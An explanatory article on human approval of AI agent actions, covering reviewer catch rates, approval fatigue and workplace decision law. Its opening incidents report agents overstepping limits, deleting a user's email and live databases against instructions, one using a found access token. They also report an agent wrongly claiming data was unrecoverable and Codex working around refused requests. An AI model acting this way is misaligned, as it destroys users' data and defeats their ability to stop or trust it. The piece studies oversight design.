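In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent running on a Mac mini in her home, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. But her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a session to make room for more. Compaction dropped her instruction to wait, and the agent began to trash messages in bulk.

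Yue noticed almost at once. Her screenshots, reposted by Willison (2026), show that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it not to do that at 6:01, and told it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, while it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ended the deletion by killing the processes on the machine.

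The agent could act on her email without passing an approval gate. It is unclear how much she lost permanently. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but one visible command excluded recent messages and those on a list to keep, and moved the rest to the trash, where she may have been able to recover them.

#### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had instructed the agent in writing to show him every proposed change before making it, according to SFist (2025). The agent deleted his live database anyway. It held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, Dhaka Stream reports. Replit's software didn't hold the deletion for approval, so Lemkin couldn't refuse it.

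The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and it worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduces. An agent's account of the damage is therefore a poor guide to whether a mistake can be undone. Replit's remedies relied on software rather than better instructions. According to Fortune (2025), the company automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan without touching live code.

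#### The nine-second deletion

Railway carried out deletions requested through its API instantly, and in 2026 one of its customers, PocketOS, lost a database as a result. Car rental companies use PocketOS's software to manage reservations and payments. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

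The agent had been trying to fix something unrelated, according to Abdelwahab, who writes for Railway. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, on the user's computer. The token gave the agent access to the whole account, and Railway's API carried out the deletion without requiring anyone's approval. No person could have stepped in within nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data, and it now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. The same mistake can now be undone if somebody notices within two days, and nobody has to approve each deletion.

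#### Amazon's outages

The cause of Amazon's outages is disputed. The Financial Times, as summarised by The Standard, reported that in December 2025 engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools.

Amazon says the report of a second outage is entirely false and blames the first on a person who had misconfigured access controls. It says the interruption was brief and affected only a tool for tracking costs, in one of its 39 regions. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon said in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The two accounts of the first outage are partly compatible, because an agent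 can choose a destructive action after a person has given it the access to carry it out. If Amazon is right about the permissions, it had an approval requirement that didn't cover this case. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts the Financial Times's finding that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the reference was gone before the meeting the document was written for. According to Fortune (2026), a senior executive also planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

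Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved such tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, the AI's advice could affect the website only after an engineer acted on it, and asking the same engineer to approve the change again would have added little. A colleague who knew the system might have caught the mistake, which is a good argument for requiring a second reviewer, whether or not Amazon introduced such a requirement.

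### Telling an agent to wait and making it wait

Yue and Lemkin had both told their agents to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from Yue's case that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced boundary. The model receives an instruction as one piece of text among many and may fail to follow it. Compaction may also remove the instruction, and an attacker can plant contrary instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

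Zhong and colleagues found that agents hadn't followed explicit instructions in 56 of their 290 reports. The agent ignored the instruction in 38 reports, and the instruction had dropped out of its working context in 28, with some reports counted in both groups. Better models may ignore fewer instructions, but they still can't follow instructions that are no longer in their context.

Yue's attempts to stop the agent had the same weakness because they were also messages to the agent. A person monitoring an agent needs a stop control that works without the agent's cooperation and is within reach, but Yue's was in another room.

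An enforced gate acts on the tool call instead. Yan built a system that does this by checking each call against the user's rules. If Yue's email had been behind a gate like this, with a rule to ask before deleting anything, the first bulk deletion would have waited for her approval even if compaction had erased her instruction.

Enforced gates have gaps as well. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the controls on an agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, so an agent blocked from deleting a file with the built-in tool could still delete it from the shell. The agent at PocketOS likewise bypassed the dashboard, with its 48-hour undo, by using the API. A gate is therefore safest directly in front of the database or payroll system it protects, where every route has to pass through it. The agent also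 shouldn't be able to find a token that gives it more access than its task requires.

The reviewer also needs to see what an action will do. A developer who saw only a command to clean up a test folder might well have approved the deletion of 48,218 live files. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, which recommends that permission systems make it clearer whether an action is reversible.

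Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, an experimental file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent detected the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less. Holding changes aside protects files from deletion and bad edits, but it can't retrieve data that has left the computer, so YoloFS also asks for permission before an agent opens sensitive files.

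## How often human reviewers catch a dangerous action

An approval gate prevents harm only when the reviewer catches the dangerous action. The payroll illustration assumed that reviewers catch 80% of dangerous actions, but in a large 2026 experiment, people who approved commands for a coding agent caught 13.6%.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the testing behind that decision.

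A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment with an AI agent that asked for permission as it worked. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did not run it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

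Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows that testers rarely caught what the automated reviewer missed. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, about 5%. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

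Testers were also less likely to stop a dangerous command that came later in a session. They stopped about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were mostly the ones who clicked fastest, fatigue explains only part of the decline.

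With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. It is harder to know how far the result applies outside the experiment. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so some may have approved a command they would have refused on their own laptops. They also all did the same kind of work, answering a stream of technical prompts. People can do much better under other conditions. In Yan's study, participants who approved or refused each of 18 actions described in plain language blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond their instructions.

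Some evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, looking for actions about as harmful as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained such an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own mode, though, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

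A catch rate this low can remove most of a gate's value. If the payroll officer caught only 13.6% of frauds, her review would save $4.08 per request and cost about $3.50. If she caught only 5%, as the testers did on the later prompts, the gate would lose money. She may well do better than the testers, because stopping fraud is her job and an account number is easier to read than a shell command, but the company can't assume so without checking.

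### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* appeared in March 2026. Careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so such figures don't prove that nobody reads the prompts, though people often cite them as proof.

In the notation used earlier, *p* is the share of actions that are wrong, *r* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of right actions that the reviewer refuses. Then

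approval rate = 1 − *pr* − (1 − *p*)*f*

When dangerous commands are rare, a reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of how often she catches them. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. One reviewer refuses it and also refuses 29 harmless commands, perhaps because she would rather do those steps differently. Another approves the dangerous command and refuses 30 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of prompts, although the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second of zero. If harmless refusals stay the same, catching every dangerous command instead of none lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

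The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have started to propose better commands. Users also change which prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Many of the rules cover programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, so the commands that run without a prompt aren't necessarily the safe ones.

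Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They might do so because a plan usually comes before the work begins, when changing direction is easy, and describes the work in ordinary language. It also covers choices the user has opinions on, such as whether to rewrite a module or patch it. A prompt to run a command arrives in the middle of the work, and the user has to decipher it before the agent can continue.

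The 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans either, because many rejected plans are probably harmless ones that the user wants to revise. Nobody has substituted a dangerous plan in 1,053 sessions to measure how often users reject it. Even a user who reads a plan carefully may miss the danger, because the plan can omit the detail that matters, such as a thief's account number.

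### Prompts that a careful reader can't judge

Zhong and colleagues identified problems with user review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, for example by turning on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do, so even reading every word would not have revealed the danger. A few reports involved both problems.

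In one of their examples, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched for the result. It also included an option to stop being asked about the command that makes such edits. A short prompt can be just as unhelpful. Running a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. If an attacker has tampered with a software package the project uses, an ordinary build command can read the user's login keys, and the user sees only the build command.

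Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Overly strict limits can have the same effect. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection to let the agent delete duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

Public reports can't show how often review works, because when a reviewer reads an approval prompt, spots the problem and refuses, there is no damage and usually no report. The 105 cases are still useful for learning how review fails.

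Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. One third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read any of the requests.

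About 77% of these practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so for unexpected requests. If people did this in practice, the testers should have caught far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The two groups worked in different settings, which may explain some of the gap, but people also tend to overestimate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers' self-reports and suspect that more people became less careful than admitted it.

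The study also warns against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who clicks "allow" 40 times may want the agent to proceed without asking, or may be tired or in a hurry. Software that learns from those clicks could create a permanent rule from approvals the person gave without paying attention.

Refusing a dangerous action doesn't always prevent the harm. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex was still respecting the refusals. An experiment counts a refusal as a catch, but in real work a refusal prevents harm only if the agent can't reach the same result another way.

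### The case against asking again and again

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that companies overrate human approval, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He bases this on the normalization of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. His example is an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day, responds to fewer after weeks of false alarms, and eventually misses a real emergency.

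Approval requests seem very likely to produce this effect. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who stops reading has about a 90% chance of approving the next 100 without harm. She finishes sooner and concludes from experience that reading was unnecessary. Brandwine's example also suggests that telling reviewers to try harder won't help much, since nurses already know that a patient's life may depend on their response.

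Tony Garcia, the security chief at Infineo, a smaller company, describes the same problem in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*. He says that his company's agents can produce dozens of code changes a day, and a person must approve each one. If 99% of them are fine, he expects reviewers to approve the one that isn't. He worries about this more than about agents that deceive their reviewers, but he would still require a person's approval for irreversible actions.

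Brandwine would rather hold people accountable for the agents they deploy. Amazon's logs record that an agent acted on behalf of a named employee, who remains responsible if it causes an outage. This gives people a reason to limit what their agents can do, but it can't stop a particular deletion. Amazon also still requires peer review for access to live systems. Having a colleague check an occasional change is compatible with Brandwine's argument, which is about asking the same person over and over.

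*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is the best reply to Brandwine. It accepts his account of what happens but disputes the cause, arguing that today's agents ask for approval in ways that wear reviewers out and that better design could prevent much of the damage. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor them. Companies could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and choose reviewers who gain nothing from an approval.

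The paper argues that people's adaptation to search engines does not show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine's user evaluates a list of results, while an agent's user has to authorise a step in a plan that is already under way. Clearer explanations help, but they are not enough, because they can be wrong and can make a reviewer more willing to agree. Reviewers also become less careful over hours of approvals, and no screen design will prevent this.

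*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which more informative screens cut approvals of unsafe requests from 55.0% to 24.2%. Poor prompts are therefore probably part of the reason for the 13.6%. But half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which would keep most people alert, so the result doesn't show how a reviewer will perform after six months in which almost every request was harmless.

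Sending a reviewer fewer requests can make her worse at recognizing dangerous ones. Suppose a company cuts its officer's load to five requests a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. She'll see a dangerous one about every 200 working days, and by then may have forgotten what it looks like. If the company instead sends her only the riskiest requests, of which one in 20 is dangerous, she'll see one about every four days. A company that wants fewer approvals should therefore remove the safest requests first, because cutting requests at random would make the reviewer less tired but leave her just as unused to finding dangerous ones.

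The company can also plant errors, as Anthropic did in its experiment. If it adds 20 fake fraudulent requests to the payroll officer's queue over several months, all harmless if approved, and she catches 16, her estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. The estimate is rough, but the whole interval is well above the 12% catch rate at which requiring her approval breaks even. A missed test could also prompt the company to give her a break or some retraining. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results for other purposes. Reviewers may also learn to spot the tests instead of real fraud.

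### How many requests can one person answer?

A reviewer has time to judge only so many requests, and she may not have the attention to judge all of them well. With the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, the median decision took 33.2 seconds. At that pace, one reviewer can handle about 108 requests an hour.

She can't work at that rate without a long queue, because requests arrive unevenly. If *μ* is the number she can answer in an hour and *λ* is the number that arrive, the standard formula for a queue with one server gives

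mean time to an answer = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*) hours

This includes both the wait and the decision itself.

| Requests per hour | Share of her time spent reviewing | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 50% | 66 seconds |
| 80 | 74% | About 2 minutes |
| 100 | 92% | About 7 minutes |
| 105 | 97% | About 17 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |

When 120 requests arrive each hour, she falls behind by nearly 12 an hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, about 93 requests are waiting, and she needs another 50 minutes to reach the last one.

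Like the earlier queue calculation, the formula assumes random arrivals and exponentially distributed decision times. It also assumes that one reviewer answers in order of arrival, never takes a break and doesn't speed up when the queue gets longer.

The table also treats the median decision time as the average, which is almost certainly too optimistic because a few long decisions pull the average above the median. If decision times were exponentially distributed with a median of 33.2 seconds, the average would be about 48 seconds. The reviewer could then handle only 75 requests an hour, so 100 an hour would be too many.

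A queue of requests from agents can't grow forever if each agent stops to wait for approval, because a stopped agent sends no more requests. With five agents, at most five requests are waiting, and delays leave agents idle instead of making the queue endless. Queues of alerts, emails or payroll requests can grow without limit, because new ones keep arriving whether or not anyone has answered the earlier ones.

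On the table's assumptions, at 100 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer would cut the mean time to an answer from seven minutes to about 42 seconds. Halving the number of requests instead would cut it to about a minute with one reviewer.

When 40 requests are waiting, most people click faster. This shortens the queue and makes the average turnaround look good, but they catch a smaller share of the dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review until she catches only 20%. The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions, most of them hard to judge. When the software sent her every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when it sent her only the riskiest 64% of actions and let the rest run, even though some of the rest were dangerous.

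The simulation's result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and nobody measured that fatigue. Her initial catch rate is also far too high. Testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, less than the simulated reviewer catches when she is exhausted.

An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the same simulation, when the software sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, this attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When it sent her 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. Sending fewer actions for review delays the attack, but an attacker who can generate enough requests will still exhaust the reviewer.

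*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting, the number of approvals per hour and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When requests exceed the limit, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. For the reviewer in the table, a limit of 54 requests an hour would leave her without a request to review half the time. That spare time keeps the average answer close to a minute, and filling it with more requests would make the agents wait longer.

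## Hiring, dismissal and other decisions about workers

The case for human approval is strongest when an agent's action could cost someone a job. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* describes an employer whose AI reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A person then checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, for which the employer can't lawfully punish her. Without that check, she could have lost her income even though the company's own records showed that she was on protected leave.

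The argument for requiring human approval has four premises: the decision changes a person's livelihood, the employer owes that person reasons and a way to contest them, somebody must answer for the decision, and a day's wait does little harm. All four are true of most dismissals but less reliably true of other decisions about workers, especially when a large employer rejects thousands of applicants.

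### The decision changes a person's livelihood

A wrongful dismissal can cost a worker so much that requiring a manager's approval is worthwhile even if the manager misses most of the errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 20 of the dismissals an agent proposes is wrong, and each wrong one costs the worker $40,000 in lost pay before they find similar work. A review costs $60 of the manager's time, and a day's delay costs $200 in wages if the dismissal is justified and nothing if it is wrong. If the manager never blocks a justified dismissal, review costs an average of $250 per proposed dismissal ($60 plus 95% of $200). Catching every wrong dismissal would save an average of $2,000 per proposal, so review breaks even if the manager catches 12.5% of them. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a manager who caught wrong dismissals at that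 rate would save slightly more than the reviews cost.

The problem with the premise is that almost everything in human resources affects somebody's livelihood a little. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection in 2025 when he vetoed a bill that would have required human review of dismissals and required employers to give notice of many other uses of automated tools. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he called the bill "overly broad" and complained that it imposed notices on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

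An agent that schedules shifts doesn't need a manager's approval to move one shift from Tuesday to Wednesday, but cutting a worker's hours from 40 a week to 15 is close to dismissing her. The agent could also make that cut through dozens of small changes, none of which looks serious. The employer should therefore base the approval threshold on the total effect of these changes, for example by requiring approval before they reduce anyone's monthly pay by more than 5%.

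### The employer owes the worker reasons and a way to contest them

A worker often knows things that the company doesn't. If the timecard machine at the back entrance was broken for a week, the people who used that entrance can say so, but a manager who reads the agent's report may not know.

An appeal could give the worker reasons and a hearing without requiring a person to approve each decision before the agent acts. A person would review only the decisions that somebody contests, which takes far less time than reviewing them all.

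Relying on appeals to correct an agent's decisions works well for a shift assignment, which a supervisor can change the same day, but badly for a dismissal. If a fifth of wrongly dismissed workers appeal and the reviewer recognises 80% of the mistakes, appeals catch only 16% of the wrongful dismissals. A worker who wins her job back after six weeks may already have missed her rent. Rejected applicants are in an even weaker position, because most learn only that the company chose someone else, which gives them little to base an appeal on.

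### Somebody must answer for the decision

An employer is responsible for an unlawful dismissal whether or not a manager approved it. A sceptic could therefore argue that the approval only records who approved the dismissal, and that the company may use this record to shift blame onto a junior employee who had 40 seconds to look at the case.

That describes some approvals fairly. But legal liability only helps a worker who can bring a claim, and to do that she needs to find out why she lost her job. A manager who made the decision can explain it to her and to a court, and they can question the explanation. An agent can also produce an explanation, but it may not describe what led to the output. Approval helps the worker here only if the manager had time to form a view and the power to refuse.

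### A day's wait costs little

Delaying a dismissal by a day usually costs the employer a day's wages. Even when the matter is urgent, the employer can usually deal with the urgent part now and make the final decision later. If it fears that an employee is about to steal customer data, it can suspend her access today, keep paying her, and decide next week whether to dismiss her.

Hiring is different because of the volume of applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million applications for 1,700 job postings, or about 2,350 per posting, all screened by one vendor's AI. At five minutes per application, a recruiter would need 196 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read those for one posting. By then some of the best applicants would have taken other jobs, and everyone else would have waited a month for an answer.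 At 48 seconds per application, the recruiter would still need four days and would miss a lot.

Companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI, partly because AI has made applying easier.

So the premise fails for mass screening. A company can still involve people in other ways, such as having a recruiter set the criteria, decide borderline cases and check a sample of rejections. How far the law allows this depends on where the applicant lives.

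### What the law requires of a reviewer

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What the human reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Applies | Weigh the relevant data and change the decision |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Applies | Take a meaningful part, or review the decision when the person asks |
| California: privacy regulations | Employers must comply by 1 January 2027 | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and change the decision |
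| California: SB 947 | Applies from 1 July 2027 | Corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Applies to employment systems from 2 December 2027 | Understand the system, resist automation bias, and override or stop it |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a job is a standard example. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's highest court reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human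 intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, rejections still count as "solely" automated if software marks 2,000 applicants for rejection and a recruiter only clicks "confirm". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. However, under the same guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need fully automated sifting to draw up a shortlist, which could bring the sifting within the contract exception.

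A company might also try to avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from another company. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had given a woman a low credit score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get the score explained, because the lender couldn't explain it and SCHUFA, which could, would not have counted as making a decision.

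In the SCHUFA case, which was about credit, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The court's reasoning seems to fit hiring well. If a vendor scores applicants and the employer almost never interviews anyone with a low score, the score may already be the decision, even though a recruiter sends the rejection. The court didn't set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong.

This gives employers a reason to record what the recruiter read and the cases in which she disagreed with the score, as well as the outcome of each review. They will need that evidence to show that the score didn't decide the matter.

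**The UK** has loosened its version of this rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an employer may generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as it tells the person and lets her respond, get a human to intervene and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A person might therefore not look at a British applicant's case until software has rejected her and she has asked for human intervention.

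The EU AI Act classifies many AI systems used in employment as high-risk, including those that filter applications, evaluate candidates, influence promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on personal traits or behaviour, and monitor performance. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

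Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. Oversight must match the risk and the context, and in some cases it could be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to stop it. An employer that lets a well-supervised system reject applicants on its own could therefore comply with the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone them for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the new date applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include both articles.

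**California's privacy regulations** have the clearest definition of a real review. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information; and
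- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter fails this test if she sees only a score, however long she looks at it, or if she reads the whole application but has to follow the score.

If nobody meets the test, the business must notify the person and explain on request how the technology reached the result. It must also let the person either opt out or appeal to a human reviewer, with some exceptions. It doesn't have to offer either for decisions about hiring, work allocation or pay if it uses the tool solely for that purpose and the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. In hiring, the tool may only assess the applicant's ability to do the job. This exception doesn't cover promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal, so the employer must offer an opt-out or a human appeal for those decisions.

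**SB 947**, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is the narrower successor to the bill Newsom vetoed. It covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits an employer from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate its output. The employer can't use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. An employer that relied primarily on an automated system must tell the worker so in writing and say whom she can contact about it. The worker can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

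Under California's "No Robo Bosses Act", once a worker shows that an automated system was used to discipline her, the employer has to prove that it either complied with the Act or didn't primarily rely on the system. This matters because the worker can't see how her manager reached the decision. But National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the Act doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to.

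The corroboration rule also has a weakness, because the reviewer may check the output against the same data that produced it. If the timecards are wrong, the agent's report will still match them when a manager compares the two. Personnel files, witness interviews and the worker's own account are better checks, and the statute allows the first two without requiring either.

### Do reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

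The best direct evidence comes from a University of Washington experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each scenario a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of them were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the study's purpose.

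Anyone who skipped the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. Across 1,526 scenarios, the researchers counted how often people favoured the white candidates in this way, and how the answer changed with the AI's recommendations. The recommendations were simulated, which let the researchers control the bias:

| What the participant saw | Whom people chose |
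|---|---|
| No recommendation | White and other candidates at similar rates |
| One recommended candidate from each group | White and other candidates at similar rates |
| Moderately biased recommendations, based partly on how real AI models screen résumés | Close to the AI's preferences |
| Both candidates from one group and neither from the other | The AI's preferred group, up to 90% of the time |

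People followed the AI's bias whether it matched common racial stereotypes or contradicted them. Previous experience of hiring or of AI made no clear difference. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought them poor or unimportant. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI’s biases," Kyra Wilson, the lead author, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

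The 90% figure doesn't measure how often people would choose a much worse candidate because an AI preferred him. The four candidates were equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and nothing in an individual résumé showed that the recommendation was wrong. Participants also had no job to fill and no applicant to face afterwards. Real recruiters may not do much better, though. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who were openly sceptical of AI could still defer to it when its recommendations were inconsistent.

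Taking an implicit association test before screening résumés, instead of afterwards, helped a little. The test measures unconscious associations through reaction times, and taking it first made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The first row of the table also supports having recruiters record their own choice before they see the AI's, since people who saw no recommendation treated the groups alike.

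Having a person decide without AI would not guarantee a fair result, because people also discriminate. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli (2022) in which automated screening reduced the gap between men and women in interview invitations by almost two thirds compared with screening by recruiters. A company that replaces a good tool with an unaided recruiter could make its hiring less fair.

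The larger problem is that a reviewer who sees one application at a time can't see a pattern across thousands. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators flag a job if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If a tool recommends 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio is 70%, so they would flag the job. An employer could calculate that ratio in seconds with a spreadsheet of all the recommendations.

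The study that Stanford HAI describes applied this rule to real recommendations and found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for jobs where the tool's recommendations fell short of the threshold for their group. When the researchers pooled all the vendor's jobs, the disparity disappeared, because a preference in one job cancelled out the opposite preference in another. An employer therefore has to run the test separately for each job.

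The same study found that people who applied to several employers using this vendor were more likely to be turned down everywhere than if each decision had been independent. Among people who sent four applications, 10% failed at all four. Recruiters at four companies may each believe they are providing an independent check, even though all four start from the same vendor's recommendation. The study covers only what the tool recommended, so it can't show how often recruiters overruled it.

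### Can a review requirement make things worse?

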